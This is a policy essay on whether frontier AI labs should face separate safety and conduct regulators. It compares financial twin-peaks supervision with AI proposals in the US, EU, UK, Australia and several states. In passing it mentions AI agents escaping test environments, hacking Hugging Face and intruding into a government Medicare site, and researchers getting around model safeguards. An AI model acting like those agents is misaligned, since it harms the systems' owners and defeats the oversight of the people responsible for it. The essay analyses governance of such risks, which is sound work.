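# Should frontier AI oversight be split between separate safety and conduct regulators?

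## What would it mean to split AI oversight into safety and conduct?

Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, worry governments for two different reasons. A model might help someone make a weapon, cause a severe accident or act outside its developer's control. A lab might also, like any large consumer business, mislead its customers, misuse their data or offer children an unsuitable product. Governments now have to decide who should oversee these companies, including whether one public body should handle both concerns.

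One option is to give safety and conduct separate agencies. A safety regulator would aim to prevent severe accidents, loss of control and catastrophic misuse of AI models. A conduct regulator would aim to ensure fair and lawful treatment of users, customers and the public, including honesty, privacy and the protection of minors. The idea comes from finance, where it is called "twin peaks" and a few countries have used it since the late 1990s.

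Timing matters because reformers usually inherit existing institutions. The Group of Thirty's *The Structure of Financial Supervision* (2008), a review of 17 jurisdictions by a think tank of senior figures in international finance, found that supervisory structures mostly grow out of past crises and national debates. AI oversight is newer, so governments can still choose many of the boundaries between safety and conduct agencies before those agencies have staff, budgets and powers to defend.

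### Two questions about one bank

A bank might take savings from the public, lend most of the money out as mortgages, and employ salespeople to offer investment funds to its savers. Prudential supervision checks whether a financial firm is sound enough to meet its obligations, which for this bank include paying back its depositors. The supervisor looks at how much of the owners' money could absorb losses on the loans, how quickly the bank could raise cash, and whether its managers understand the risks they are taking.

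Suppose a salesperson told a retired customer that one of the funds was as safe as a savings account, and it wasn't. The bank's capital has no bearing on whether that was fair. Conduct supervision means reading the brochure, finding out what commission the salesperson earned, and asking whether the fund suited the customer. A bank can easily do well on one kind of supervision and badly on the other. It may sell dreadful products so profitably that its accounts look excellent, and a bank that has never misled anyone may fail because it lent too much to property developers.

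Prudential and conduct supervisors also work differently. Prudential supervisors, as the Group of Thirty describes them, combine rules with private review of the firm and prefer persuasion to fines. Conduct supervisors rely on disclosure, limits on advertising and suitability standards. They tend to hire people inclined toward enforcement, while prudential agencies want people who can scrutinize a business plan. The two aims can also conflict. A bank running short of cash would like to keep quiet while it fixes the problem, since publicity could make it worse, but anyone buying its shares that week would want to know. A single agency responsible for both the bank's survival and honest disclosure would then face a mandate conflict, in which pursuing one legal objective harms another or draws staff and attention from it.

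Britain had a clear case of each kind of failure in the 1990s. The failure of soundness was at Barings, a centuries-old merchant bank that collapsed in 1995 after a futures trader in Singapore built up large unhedged positions. The failure of conduct began when salespeople on commission, mostly working for insurance companies, persuaded teachers, nurses and former coal workers to leave their employers' pension schemes for personal plans that were often worse. In *The Road From "Twin Peaks" – And the Way Back*, Michael Taylor (2009) cites an official estimate that put the number of mis-sold pensions as high as 1.5 million and the compensation at some £4 billion. The true scale remained in dispute, but in *Financial Services and Markets Act* (2000), Taylor thought the final bill might be at least double. The insurers could pay it, and the complaint was about how they had treated customers,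 not about their solvency.

### Four ways to arrange the supervisors

The Group of Thirty sorted the world's financial supervisors into four structures. Each has a different perimeter, the legal limit on which firms and activities a regulator may act on. It helps to imagine that the same bank also starts selling life insurance.

Under the **institutional** approach, a firm's legal status determines which regulator oversees it. If the firm holds a banking licence, the banking regulator oversees everything it does, including selling insurance. China, Hong Kong and Mexico used this approach in 2008. Its weakness is that an insurance company selling a nearly identical policy answers to a different regulator under different rules. This invites regulatory arbitrage, in which firms arrange their business to fall under the more lenient regulator or rule. Schmulow (2015) observes in *The four methods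 of financial system regulation* that firms typically define new products with this in mind, while regulators stretch their jurisdiction to keep up.

Under the **functional** approach, a firm's regulator depends on the activity rather than the firm's licence. An insurance regulator oversees the policies and a banking regulator oversees the deposits, each for both soundness and conduct. Brazil, France, Italy and Spain were the examples. Similar products get similar treatment, but no functional regulator sees the whole firm, and somebody has to decide what each product is. In the United States, the securities regulator and the futures regulator disputed whether certain new products were securities or futures, and the Group of Thirty found that some of the business went abroad in the meantime.

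An **integrated** supervisor is one body with both the prudential and the conduct mandate for every type of financial firm. Britain, Germany, Japan and Singapore had one. It can look at our bank as a whole, and the bank deals with only one agency. But if that agency misses something, there may be no other to notice it, and a very large agency may rebuild the old boundaries as internal departments (Germany's had separate departments for separate industries).

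Under **twin peaks**, two regulators each cover banks, insurers and brokers, but for different purposes. The prudential regulator checks whether a bank can honour its deposits and insurance policies, while the conduct regulator checks how the bank sold them. Australia and the Netherlands were the two examples in 2008, and the US Treasury proposed something similar that year as a long-term goal.

The Group of Thirty concluded that no supervisory model had "proven unambiguously superior". Its evidence could hardly have supported a stronger conclusion, because it consisted of documentary research supplemented by interviews with central bankers and supervisors, and all the regulators interviewed said they were confident that their own arrangement let them do their job. The review is therefore more useful for describing the options than for judging how well they work.

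### Michael Taylor's proposal

The twin peaks design goes back to a pamphlet that Taylor, an academic who had worked at the Bank of England, wrote in December 1995 for the Centre for the Study of Financial Innovation. Britain then had many financial regulators. The Bank of England supervised banks, a government department monitored the solvency of insurers, and a commission supervised building societies. Several self-regulatory organisations regulated investment business. These are industry-funded bodies that write and enforce binding rules under a government agency's supervision. In Britain, the Securities and Investments Board supervised them.

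Schmulow (2017), in *Financial Regulatory Governance in South Africa*, lists four problems that Taylor wanted to solve, which come down to two faults. First, regulators were divided by type of firm, but the distinctions between those types were disappearing. Banks were combining with insurers, and investment banks with stockbrokers, so many more kinds of firm could endanger the financial system, and no regulator could see a whole group. Second, there were too many regulators. They fought over jurisdiction, left gaps where issues could be missed, and competed for the same few specialists, while consumers faced what Taylor called an "alphabet soup" of agencies.

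Taylor proposed merging the existing regulators into two commissions. A Financial Stability Commission would set requirements for capital and large exposures, examine firms' controls and vet their senior managers. A Consumer Protection Commission would police advertising, marketing and sales, and set minimum standards for salespeople. Both would cover firms of any legal form. The Chancellor of the Exchequer, the British finance minister, would settle conflicts between the commissions, so an elected politician would decide the trade-off instead of an agency doing so out of view.

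By October 1996, the heads of two self-regulatory organisations had endorsed the plan even though it would abolish their organisations, according to *Regulators back Taylor's twin-peaks theory* (Treanor, 1996). The Bank of England opposed the plan.

The argument so far does not explain why a government should have two regulators rather than one. Merging everything into a single regulator would remove both of the faults Taylor identified just as surely, and defenders of a single regulator soon made nearly the same case. Taylor's reason for stopping at two was that soundness and consumer protection are different jobs, and that one would come to dominate the other inside a shared agency.

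Clive Briault, an official at the new single regulator, disputed the first half of this in 1999. He argued that both jobs require a judgement about the same senior managers, internal controls and culture of compliance, so there was no reason for two agencies to make it separately. Howard Davies, the regulator's first chairman, later added with David Green that the aims agree in the long run, since customers can only deal confidently with firms that are sound. Taylor replied that the overlap exists but is small. Sloppy handling of customers may point to sloppy controls in general, but it will not reveal that the bank's whole strategy is reckless, because nobody looking into complaints is examining the strategy.

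That reply seems right, and it also applies to AI. A lab that dismisses billing complaints may well be careless about security too, but regulators cannot tell from those complaints whether its next model could help someone attack a power grid. However, the reply does not establish that two agencies are needed, since two departments within one agency, each working on different questions, might be enough.

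Britain chose a single regulator in May 1997, while Australia adopted twin peaks. Taylor attributes the British decision largely to the parliamentary timetable. He says the Treasury had time for only one major bill, on the independence of the Bank of England, and that bill could also transfer bank supervision. Taylor is not a neutral source, since his own plan lost, but an insurance industry leader gave much the same account a year after the decision.

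### The same pair applied to AI

Carried over to frontier labs, the two objectives look roughly like this.

| | Safety | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Severe accident, loss of control, catastrophic misuse | Deception, privacy breaches, unfair terms, harm to minors |
| Who bears it | Mostly people who have no dealings with the lab | Mostly users and customers |
| How often it occurs | Rarely, possibly never before | Often, and usually in small amounts |
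| Evidence needed | Tests of dangerous capabilities, security inspections, reports of near misses | Complaints, advertisements, contracts, records of how the product treated users |
| Typical remedy | Delay or restrict a model, order stronger safeguards | Compensation, fines, corrected claims, a changed product |

Many of the differences in the table follow from how often cases arise. A conduct regulator sees cases regularly, so it can learn from them and put many of them right afterwards. A safety regulator may have no cases to learn from and no way to compensate anyone, so it has to act beforehand, relying on tests and judgement.

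The analogy with banks is loose in one important respect, because prudential supervision protects a firm's ability to meet its obligations. A lab could be financially healthy while its model helps someone culture a dangerous virus, and the victims would have no contract with the lab. The closer parallel is systemic risk, the danger that one bank's failure harms people who never banked there.

Some cases would clearly belong to one regulator. If testers found before release that a model gave expert help with that virus, the safety regulator would handle it, however honestly the lab had treated its subscribers. If a lab advertised a "free" tutoring service and then quietly charged the parents, the conduct regulator would handle it, and the model's capabilities would hardly matter.

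But suppose an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, gets out of a lab's test environment and copies patient records from a hospital. The lab's loss of control is a safety failure, and the patients' loss of privacy is a conduct failure. Both regulators would want the same logs in the same week, but they might want different things done with them. Finance has had similar cases, such as the Bank of Credit and Commerce International, which collapsed after huge frauds inside it came to light. As Taylor notes, the Bank of England could say in its defence that it was a bank regulator and not a fraud investigator. Under any split, an AI regulator could likewise say that a failure was outside its remit.

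Taylor Owen, who studies media and technology policy at McGill University, made a related distinction in testimony to Canada's parliament, reproduced on openparliament.ca. Owen doubted that Canada or many other countries would have a single body oversee a broad variety of AI products, along the lines of the EU's AI Act. For AI products that people use in daily life, Owen preferred the kind of regime already developed for social media platforms, with duties to assess risks and be open about them. Owen said systemic risks need to be treated as "fundamentally different".

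This supports the distinction, though not twin peaks. Owen mentioned that health care and finance already have authorities to deal with systemic risks in their own fields, which is closer to the functional approach than to one safety regulator for all labs. "Consumer-facing" describes a product, whereas safety and conduct describe purposes. A chatbot that helps a teenager with homework may run on the same model that a safety regulator wants to examine for its knowledge of viruses. A safety regulator confined to products that consumers don't use would miss that model.

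### Splitting by objective and splitting by role

Governments can also divide oversight by role rather than by objective. An objective is what a public body is trying to achieve, such as safety or good conduct. A role is a function the body performs towards a lab, such as setting standards, testing, licensing, enforcing, promoting or buying. One agency might serve both objectives in a single role by testing models for dangerous capabilities and deceptive behaviour. A safety regulator that wrote rules, tested models and fined labs would have one objective but three roles.

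In France, one committee licensed banks and a separate commission supervised them, although the Group of Thirty records that the governor of the central bank chaired both. Britain divided the regulation of investment business in a similar way, with the Securities and Investments Board setting standards and self-regulatory organisations doing the everyday policing. The pensions scandal took place under that system. The incoming government said industry-dominated boards had held the self-regulatory organisations back from enforcing their rules, an explanation Taylor sets out but regards as open to dispute. This is a charge of capture, which means that a regulator serves the regulated industry, or a political patron, instead of its legal purpose. The Securities and Investments Board had little to threaten the organisations with short of withdrawing their recognition, which was too drastic to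 use.

If that explanation is right, a split by objective would not have helped much, because the problem was who enforced the rules and who could correct them. Adding a separate prudential agency would have left the same industry figures on the same boards, and the Securities and Investments Board with the same unusable power.

AI oversight already has divisions of this kind. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models by voluntary agreement and is not a regulator, and the US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department. Making either body independent would change who performs a role, but it wouldn't settle whether safety and conduct should share a regulator. Splitting safety from conduct wouldn't guarantee independence either, because a safety regulator could still go easy on a lab if it also had to promote the country's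 AI industry or bought the lab's models for its own use.

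## Who oversees frontier labs now, and what regulators are proposed?

Governments had consumer, privacy and competition authorities to police conduct long before there were frontier labs. These authorities have strong legal powers over almost any company that deals with the public, including a lab that sells chatbot subscriptions. Governments had to build safety oversight nearly from scratch. Britain and the United States set up institutes in 2023 that test models with the labs' consent. As of December 2026, the binding powers to go with such tests are mostly very new or still in draft outside the European Union, so most safety bodies have expertise but little authority.

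### The United States: voluntary tests and improvised controls

CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, tests models for capabilities that could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. It tests by agreement with the labs and helps write voluntary standards, but it can't make a lab hand over a model or delay a release. The department also gave it a job closer to promotion in June 2025, when it renamed the US AI Safety Institute as CAISI and asked it to guard American technology against burdensome foreign regulation.

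CAISI has no statute of its own. The Commerce Secretary created it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, so a Secretary could presumably reshape or close it. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would put CAISI into law, as Roll Call reported in *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte's broader draft that month, the Great American AI Act, would have the Commerce Secretary appoint CAISI's director, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). That would give CAISI a firmer legal footing without making it independent of the department.

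President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, kept to the voluntary approach. According to Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, it set up a framework for labs to work with federal agencies on national security assessments and ruled out compulsory licensing before release. The same month, however, the Commerce Department told the frontier lab Anthropic that it would need export licences for two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos, after researchers had found ways around their safeguards. Mills describes this as the first time the United States had applied export controls directly to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

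The department acted through an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that a particular export needs a licence. It can send one without first making a general rule or consulting the public, which helps in an emergency, but export law is a strange tool for a safety regulator. The law governs transfers to foreign countries and foreign nationals, so the department can keep a model from a buyer in Germany but has little control over what an American customer does with the same model. The controls on Fable 5 were also temporary.

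The United States doesn't formally license frontier models, but its practice seems to be different. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a briefing from the newsletter Transformer, says that a law requiring federal approval before release would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. If so, labs face a kind of licensing without published criteria or a settled route of appeal.

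The White House also has its own safety body, a presidential task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and it has given frontier labs until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, Hashim and colleagues report. So far it has set this requirement and left the checking to private firms. Congress has passed no law on what happens to a lab that misses the deadline. Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, have written to Clayton and the White House science office asking for a comprehensive approach to AI safety and cyber threats, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach to AI*.

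Oversight of conduct is more settled. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices in most industries, along with children's privacy law. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including the frontier labs OpenAI and xAI, to explain how they measure and limit the effects of companion chatbots on children. Unlike CAISI's model tests, which labs can decline, FTC orders for information are legally binding, and the FTC can take a lab to court for ignoring one.

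### Three bills in Congress

Three bills would give the federal government a safety regulator with legal powers. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released the draft text of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day, and Representative Lori Trahan has revised an earlier bill, the FRONTIER Act. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to run a system of evaluations for advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous models.

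| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Government evaluators inside the labs | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| What a lab must satisfy | Federal safety standards | A licensing process for advanced models | An evaluation regime without binding federal safety standards |
| Who can block release | The Commerce Secretary | The government, whose approval a lab needs before release | The government, if a model is dangerous |
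| Stronger state laws | Survive | Survive | Survive |

Of the proposals, the SAFE AI Act would regulate a lab's internal work most extensively. Evaluators would test models before the lab used them internally, as well as before it released them. The earlier tests matter because an agent can escape from a test environment or attack another company's systems even if it has never been released. CAISI could also require labs to keep growth in their models' capabilities within set bounds and to maintain a given level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

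The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. If an agent broke into a hospital's systems, the hospital could claim against the lab even if it had never been a customer. This would give victims a route to compensation that a safety regulator can't easily offer.

Its weakness is the timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months, and labs can release several generations of models in that time. Until then, the Secretary could stop a dangerous model but would lack the full system of evaluations and standards for recognizing one.

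The bills differ mainly in who would test the models. Under SAFE, the government would set standards, test models and decide whether a lab could release them. MONITOR and FRONTIER would have outside organisations do the testing but leave the final decision to the government. All three bills are about dangerous models and leave open who should oversee conduct, so privacy and consumer protection would presumably stay with the FTC and the states.

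Bank examiners may work full time inside the largest firms. A policy paper, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), proposes dedicated examiners inside AI labs, modelled on federal oversight of major financial institutions and nuclear power plants. Under the proposal, a group of standards, energy, defence, intelligence and health agencies would agree on hazard levels and the safeguards for each. Embedding examiners is a method from prudential supervision, but a government could adopt it with one regulator or two, because it doesn't determine who handles complaints from a lab's users.

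These powers could also go to bodies other than Commerce. Another bipartisan bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. The bill's sponsors cited an incident in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. There are also proposals for an industry-funded body like FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for American brokers.

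The three bills treat state law differently from the summer's proposals. The Great American AI Act would have overridden state laws for three years, as Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and DLA Piper's lawyers thought it could displace the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. In July the original FRONTIER Act narrowed the override to three specific functions and left states free to regulate deployment (how companies put models to use), according to the online commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

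The summer versions would have roughly divided oversight between the federal government, which would have overseen how labs develop models, and the states, which would have overseen how companies use them on the public. This differs from a split between safety and conduct, because a lab may misuse personal data while developing a model, and a model already on sale may help someone plan an attack. But it was closer to a division by objective than the current bills, which let a state regulate both.

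The July bill also offers one possible perimeter for frontier labs, based on the scale of a lab's work rather than its legal status or products. Any developer that trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations would have had to publish transparency reports and report incidents. A developer with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have had to register, publish a safety framework and undergo an annual independent audit.

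### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 splits oversight between two existing offices. Large developers must publish documents on their safety practices and report severe incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, while the attorney general enforces the law with civil penalties, according to TechBriefly's *California enacts Transparency in Frontier AI Act SB 53* (2025). The emergency office otherwise handles disasters such as earthquakes and wildfires, so it is well placed to respond to an accident, but that work does not make it a supervisor of software companies.

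The attorney general also enforces California's consumer protection law, so the same office could sue a lab for breaking the safety law and for misleading its subscribers, perhaps over the same incident. California therefore has one enforcer for both safety and conduct, although the state never set out to create an integrated AI regulator.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law in December 2025, her office announced a new oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services that would assess large developers and publish annual reports. The attorney general can sue developers that fail to report or that make false statements,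 with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation.

New York's new AI office sits within the state's financial services department, which is an integrated supervisor. The state formed the department in 2011 by merging its banking and insurance departments, and it oversees both the financial soundness of banks and insurers and their treatment of customers, though securities cases go to the attorney general. The department's other staff will know a good deal about holding two mandates at once, but the law gives the AI office only a safety mandate, with no general conduct mandate over labs.

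Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. Private auditors will fill this role, which neither California nor New York assigned to anyone.

All three laws rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this approach as the right starting point, arguing that AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. The argument has some merit, since a rule written for one generation of models may not fit the next. But such laws work best when a lab has broken a promise. If the lab promised too little in the first place, it may satisfy the law with an accurate report and an honest framework while the danger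 remains.

### The European Union: models in Brussels, applications in the member states

The EU already has a safety regulator with binding powers over frontier labs, the European Commission's AI Office. Under the AI Act of 2024, it supervises general-purpose models wherever their developers are based. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a lab to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the lab up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

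National authorities enforce most of the Act's rules on applications, such as software that screens job applicants. The Act therefore divides oversight mainly between models and their uses, which is closer to the functional approach in finance than to twin peaks. A national authority may consider an application's safety and fairness together. The AI Office also has mixed objectives, because its rules for models cover copyright and training-data disclosure as well as catastrophic risk. It also helps encourage European AI development.

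That line is hard to maintain when one company makes both the model and the product. The Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments proposed in November 2025, would give the AI Office sole responsibility for most applications that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and for AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. This would put a frontier lab's chatbot and its underlying model under one supervisor, which is a step toward a single regulator. The package would also postpone the rules for high-risk applications.

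Other conduct regulators keep their own powers. In 2023, before the AI Act became law, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, citing the lack of age checks among other reasons. ChatGPT, OpenAI's main product, went offline in Italy for about four weeks. Labs are therefore wrong to expect conduct supervision to be milder than safety supervision, and a safety regulator can't assume that it alone will decide whether a model stays available.

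### The United Kingdom: a tester without powers, for now

AISI can examine a model and advise ministers about it but can't punish a lab. Regulators with much wider remits oversee labs' conduct. The Information Commissioner's Office enforces data protection law, Ofcom enforces online safety duties, and the Competition and Markets Authority can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law.

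The government now wants binding powers over AI safety. On 12 October 2026 it announced it would look at using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services from AI risks, including loss of control. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) also promises work on reporting serious incidents and near misses.

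Within days the government tabled a new clause for the bill. According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), the clause would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and require developers to run tests, with sanctions for those that refused. A developer could be covered as a critical supplier, for example because an energy company used its model. Coverage would therefore depend partly on who a lab's customers were, and a model with alarming capabilities might not be covered if no essential service used it.

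Smith opposes the clause because the government introduced it so late that Parliament would have little chance to examine it. This is a fair objection whether or not the powers are justified. Smith also warns about losing access to new models, citing research by the Centre for the Governance of AI that found 7% of model releases came later in the UK than in the US, or not at all. The figure for the EU was 11%. These figures support the warning less than they appear to, because Britain had no frontier AI law that could have caused its delays. They must have had other causes, such as existing privacy and online safety rules or the labs' own commercial decisions.

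The clause would give several roles to a government that also uses frontier AI in its own cyber defences and relies on it for economic growth. A parliamentary committee has instead called for a regulator separate from AISI.

### Australia: a new safety regulator beside older conduct bodies

Australia decided to create an AI safety regulator after an OpenAI agent intruded into a government Medicare website. The regulator would enforce standards on every frontier AI company that wants to operate in the country, according to the Associated Press' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). Companies would have to keep security controls throughout a model's development and use, manage serious risks, and quickly report incidents, including "misaligned behavior", in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. The government has promised financial penalties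 but has not yet given amounts.

The regulator would work with Australia's existing AI Safety Institute, which already tests frontier systems. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* also describes duties to commission independent model evaluations and publish safety frameworks. Australia would therefore divide safety oversight by role, with much of the technical expertise in the institute, enforcement in the regulator, and some of the testing done by outside evaluators.

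Responsibility for conduct is spread more widely. Australia already has a consumer and competition regulator, a privacy commissioner and an online safety commissioner. The Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities* adds a digital duty of care, which would oblige AI companies to design their products safely and act early against potential harm. The communications minister leads that work, the attorney-general leads privacy reform, and an assistant minister in the Treasury portfolio is examining consumer law on matters such as AI agents that shop for people. A chatbot that manipulated a teenager into buying something could raise issues in all three areas.

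In *AI in Australia's interests*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese conceded that the Australian government had so far dealt with AI issue by issue and sector by sector. He set up an Office of AI in his own department to coordinate the work.

### Classifying the arrangements

| Place | Main safety body | Main conduct bodies | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal government, now | CAISI, Commerce export officials, Super Intelligence Force | FTC | Unplanned patchwork |
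| US federal government, under any of the three bills | New regulator in Commerce | Probably still the FTC | Split by objective, with some testing outside government under MONITOR and FRONTIER |
| California | Office of Emergency Services and attorney general | Attorney general, privacy agency | Split by role, with one main enforcer for both objectives |
| New York | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Attorney general | Split by role |
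| Illinois | State authorities and, from 2028, private auditors | Attorney general | Split by role |
| European Union | AI Office | AI Office in part, national authorities | Single regulator for models, patchwork for their uses |
| United Kingdom | AISI | Privacy, online safety and competition regulators | Unplanned patchwork, moving toward a split by objective |
| Australia, as planned | AI safety regulator | Privacy, online safety and consumer regulators | Split by objective, with several conduct bodies |

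The American bills and the Australian plan fit the label "split by objective" only loosely. Taylor's twin peaks proposal had one conduct regulator for a whole industry, equal in standing to the safety regulator. A lab in Australia would face one specialist safety regulator and at least three conduct regulators, all of which have much more than AI to oversee. If those bodies disagreed about a model, or each left a problem to the others, somebody would have to step in. Taylor gave that task to the finance minister. Australia's Office of AI is well placed to do something similar, but Albanese has asked it only to coordinate ministers' work, not to decide between regulators.

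## Why might a regulator with two objectives neglect one of them?

California's attorney general enforces both AI safety law and consumer law. The office might neglect one of these jobs because they compete for the same staff and attention, or because a step that serves one objective harms the other.

More money would ease crowding out, since the attorney general could hire more lawyers, but it wouldn't ease a direct conflict, such as when a lab would have to both keep and delete the same conversation. Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (2000) also treat the diversion of effort and conflicts between tasks as separate issues in their short review of economic theory about people with several tasks.

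### Tasks that are hard to measure

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, gave the standard economic account of crowding out. They consider an employer and a worker who divides effort among several tasks. In one of their examples, critics of paying teachers by their pupils' test scores argue that teachers would concentrate on the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

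In the simplest version, the worker puts effort t₁ into a task whose results the employer can measure, and t₂ into a task whose results nobody can measure. The worker earns a fixed wage plus a bonus at rate α for measured performance, which is t₁ plus random error. The model assumes that both tasks are equally tiring, so the burden on the worker, C(t₁ + t₂), depends only on total effort. It also assumes that people will do some work without a bonus, and that the employer gets nothing of value if the worker ignores the unmeasured task.

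With a bonus, the worker adds effort to the measured task until the bonus rate, α, equals C′(t₁ + t₂), the personal burden of a little more work. An hour on the unmeasured task would be the same burden but earn nothing, so the worker spends no time on it (t₂ = 0). Without a bonus, the worker does less in total but has no reason to prefer either task, and will divide the time as the employer asks. The employer therefore does best by paying a flat wage, even though a bonus would raise measured output.

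That result is extreme because the model treats the tasks as perfect substitutes. Acemoglu's (2024) lecture notes, *Career Concerns and Multitasking*, give a milder version, in which a higher bonus raises effort on the measured task and lowers it on the other whenever more work on one makes work on the other harder.

If work on one task makes the other easier, rewarding the measured task helps both. Clive Briault argued for a single financial regulator on roughly these grounds. At an AI lab, the overlap would probably be largest in security, since an examiner who checked how the lab protected users' conversations would learn something about how it protected its model weights.

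Holmstrom and Milgrom also asked how an employer should divide tasks between two equally able workers. In their model, one worker should get the tasks that are hardest to measure and the other the tasks that are easiest. The employer can then reward the measurable work strongly without drawing anyone away from the rest. This is the model's best support for separating safety from conduct. However, Holmstrom and Milgrom assumed that the employer could group tasks freely, and they acknowledged that tasks such as producing output and maintaining quality can't always be separated. Their result also supports only separate jobs, which could both exist within one agency.

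### Reputation instead of a bonus

Civil servants rarely earn large bonuses, so their pay may be close to the flat wage that works best in the model, but the head of an agency also has a career to think about. Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1999), in *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part I*, note that elections, promotions and future private-sector jobs are major reasons for people in government to work hard.

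They start from an earlier model of Holmström's, in which performance is y = θ + a + ε, or talent plus effort plus luck. Outsiders see only the performance and use it to estimate talent. The official works hard today in order to look talented tomorrow. The reputational reward for a little more effort is proportional to

variance of talent / (variance of talent + variance of luck).

If luck and talent have equal variance, this fraction is one half. If luck's variance is nine times talent's, the fraction is one tenth, and hard work does little for the official's reputation.

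If the official has a second task that draws on the same talent but is affected by separate luck, outsiders have two results to judge by, so each counts for less. When talent and the luck on each task all have the same variance, a unit of effort on either task improves the official's reputation by a third of a unit, compared with half a unit when there is only one task. The official therefore has less reason to work hard at either.

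In *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II*, Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole apply this kind of model to government agencies and conclude that multiple missions weaken officials' incentives and specialization strengthens them. The problem is worse when missions are "fuzzy", meaning outsiders aren't sure which ones the agency is pursuing. For example, if a combined AI regulator closed few consumer cases one year, a legislator might not know whether its staff had been idle or busy inspecting labs.

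A separate safety regulator would have a clearer mission, but its results wouldn't be much easier to judge, because serious accidents are so rare that its record would mostly reflect luck. Dewatripont and colleagues also find that professionalization gives an agency a sense of mission, and that may matter more here. Biologists and security engineers can judge one another's tests without waiting for a disaster, and an examiner may care a good deal about the opinion of these peers.

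### American agencies with several goals

Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, uses this theory to explain how US federal agencies behave. He predicts that an agency will underperform on goals that are hard to measure and that interfere with more measurable ones, even if it is free of capture and its staff want what Congress wants. Congress can't pay an agency by results, but it can call the agency's head to an unpleasant hearing, cut its budget or take away part of its jurisdiction. These incentives are blunt and depend on what Congress can see.

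Biber's main example is the Forest Service, which must produce timber and protect wildlife and wilderness. Timber is easier to count than rare animals, which may be hard even to find. As timber became more valuable, the service reopened some land it had closed to commercial logging. Congress responded in part with the Wilderness Act of 1964, which reserved decisions about wilderness areas for Congress itself.

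Biber admits that Congress may have wanted some of this neglect, because it also pressed the Forest Service for higher timber sales. This weakens the case for a split, because a Congress that wanted timber could have created a separate wilderness agency and then underfunded it.

*Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018) found that US federal agencies with more programmes performed worse, largely because they were more likely to have to support and restrain the same people or firms. But legislatures don't assign programmes at random, and an agency with many of them may simply have harder work. The finding also applies more directly to an agency that both promotes and polices AI companies than to one that combines safety with conduct, since safety and conduct regulation both involve restraining labs.

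### Where the examiners go

Suppose a single AI regulator has 20 safety examiners, whose inspections cut the yearly chance of a serious accident from 2% to 1%. The agency's head, who serves a four-year term, could move them to consumer complaints, where each would close ten cases a month. These numbers are invented, but the problem doesn't depend on their exact values.

The inspections reduce the chance of at least one accident during the term from about 7.8% (1 − 0.98⁴) to about 3.9% (1 − 0.99⁴).

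| Over a four-year term | Examiners stay on safety | Examiners move to complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a serious accident | 3.9% | 7.8% |
| Chance of no serious accident | 96.1% | 92.2% |
| Extra consumer cases closed | 0 | 9,600 |

If an accident would do $50 billion of harm, the inspections are worth about $500 million a year to the public. If the average consumer case recovers $1,000, the inspectors would recover $2.4 million a year by working on complaints instead, so they should keep doing inspections.

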